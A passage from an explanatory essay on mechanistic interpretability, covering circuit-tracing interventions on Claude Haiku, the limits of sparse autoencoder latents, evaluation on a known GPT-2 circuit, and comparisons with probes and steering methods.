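The graph describes the transcoder, which might reach the same answer in a different way from Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on Haiku itself, after they had settled on the labels and groups of latents. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the group for naming a capital, and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made Haiku give words that were not capitals.

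They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents stood for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than an arbitrary wrong answer would have been, because damage to the network could produce many wrong answers but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. The later layers must have used the inserted latents to retrieve that state's capital.

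In another case, Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and activated a latent for "green". This changed the final word when they did it at the line break but not at other tokens, so the size of the intervention alone cannot explain the result.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in more detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They usually changed whole groups of latents, held attention fixed, and reported results for the layer where the change had the largest effect. The graph is guaranteed to match the model for direct effects on latents before that layer, so Lindsey and colleagues give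 more weight to changes in the final output.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablation. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. A partial success can easily look complete. For example, when Haiku adds 36 and 59, suppressing the latents for a final digit of 6 changes the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the final digits. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 should then give 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but it gives 91.

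### Why an effect need not show use

Steering often uses larger pushes than the network ever produces, and any large enough push will change the output. Suppose a later layer reads a property along a unit direction w. Pushing the activation by α along a unit direction d changes that reading by α(w·d). In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, w·d typically has a magnitude of about 0.02 for a random d, so a random push can change the reading as much as a push along w if it is about 50 times as long. Ameisen and colleagues often set latents to the negative of their original values, which is outside the range the latents can produce. Comparing each edit with random pushes of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to the latent. Such controls matter because autoencoders with mostly random decoder directions have matched trained ones on causal editing.

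A different problem is that the model's performance can depend heavily on the remainder. Marks and colleagues found that the remainder made up between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, yet removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. They also cite evidence that the size and direction of the remainder are partly predictable from the activation, so it cannot be pure noise.

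For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were remainders, the parts the transcoder failed to reconstruct. If a model stores part of a concept in the remainder, ablating the concept's latent may have little effect even though the model uses the concept. The latents may also look like a complete mechanism when they are only the part that researchers have described.

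A latent may also be a mixture of variables, only some of which the network uses. Suppose later layers refuse when an activation points along u, which stands for harmful intent, and ignore a perpendicular direction v, which stands for weapons. An autoencoder trained on texts where the two often occur together might learn the direction

d = 0.6u + 0.8v

and a researcher might label it "weapons". Steering by 5d adds 3u and 4v, and the model refuses more often because of the 3u. The intervention works, but the conclusion that the model refuses because it has detected weapons is wrong. Harmless questions about weapons in museums, and harmful questions about something else, would help to separate the two variables.

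A latent's effect can match its label even when the label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a latent as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels predict that activating the latent will promote answers ending in 5. They found the mistake by looking at the latent's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. Such an exhaustive check is not possible for a concept like refusal.

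Latents can also be narrower than their effects suggest. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Many latents promoted the word, but none was active on all twelve prompts, so they grouped latents by hand. An intervention on such a group can show that the model uses something its members share, but the researcher chose the group. Better training may reduce some of these problems. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Miller and colleagues in which a penalty on overlapping directions reduced interference between features during interventions.

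### A task with a known circuit

Mixtures are easier to detect when researchers know which variables a network uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task for which earlier researchers had worked out the circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit detects which name occurs twice and where, excludes that name, and copies the other one.

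Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. The direction for "Mary occurs once" is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average on all sentences. An activation is then approximately

x ≈ average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

They used this dictionary as a standard for three tests. The first replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures whether the model can still do the task. The second removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the part the reconstruction misses, to see whether the model fails. The third changes one attribute, for example by subtracting the direction for "John" and adding the one for "Mary". An edit succeeds if the model gives the same answer as it does with the real activation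 from a sentence with the new name.

For an autoencoder, the corresponding edit removes one latent and adds another. This edit could be misleading if the autoencoder had one latent for every combination of the three attributes, because swapping two latents would then replace all three at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Ordinary autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did well on the first two tests but much worse than the supervised dictionary on editing. Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary, as did TopK autoencoders. Both came closest when the method chose the latents that best reproduced the target activation, rather than those whose activity best matched the attribute. The latents with the best descriptions were therefore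 not always the most useful for editing. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse, so training had found something the task depends on.

This is the best evidence so far that autoencoders can learn directions close to variables a network is known to use. But the successful autoencoders were trained only on this kind of sentence. Ordinary autoencoders trained on general web text, which are closer to what researchers use when they don't know the circuit, did poorly on all three tests. According to Sharkey and colleagues, using the reconstructions reduced GPT-2's performance by 10 per cent when the autoencoders were trained on task data and by 40 per cent when they were trained on general text.

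### Comparisons with simpler methods

Most comparisons measure which method works best, without a known circuit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets and found that latents did no better. The tests included conditions where latents might be expected to help, such as few examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar kinds of text. Sharkey and colleagues mention one of the individual successes, a latent that Kantamneni's group found to be more accurate than the official labels of a dataset on grammatical sentences.

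Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe limited to about 20 autoencoder latents learned the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed only part of the gap.

*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma-2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Dana Arad and colleagues (2025) later found that part of the problem was the choice of latents. Researchers had picked latents by the texts that activated them, but few latents both respond clearly to a concept and promote it in the output. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering with sparse autoencoders two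 to three times as effective and brought it close to supervised methods.

Losing such a comparison is weak evidence that a latent is wrong. A probe may win by using information that the network contains but never uses, so it detects the concept better while describing the network less accurately. "Harmful intent" may also be the researchers' category, while the model has separate variables for theft, weapons and self-harm. Sharkey and colleagues allow that the autoencoder may be working correctly and the model may not use the concept. Winning is also weak evidence that a latent is right, since a prompt can steer a model very well without revealing anything about its variables.

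Failure on unfamiliar texts is more relevant, because a latent that tracked the variable a model uses to recognise harm should fire wherever the model recognises harm. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, an ordinary probe could still detect harmful intent in the unfamiliar requests, so the information was available and the chosen latents had missed some of it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that do not determine which variables an autoencoder should learn.

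An intervention could help determine whether the problem lies with the latents or the concept. A researcher could remove the probe's direction from the activations on unfamiliar harmful requests, ablate the chosen latents in a separate run, and compare how often the model refuses. If only removing the direction reduced refusals, and a random change of the same size did not, the dictionary would have missed something the model uses. If neither removing the direction nor ablating the latents reduced refusals, the probe might have been reading information that plays no part in refusal, or the model might have another way to produce refusals.
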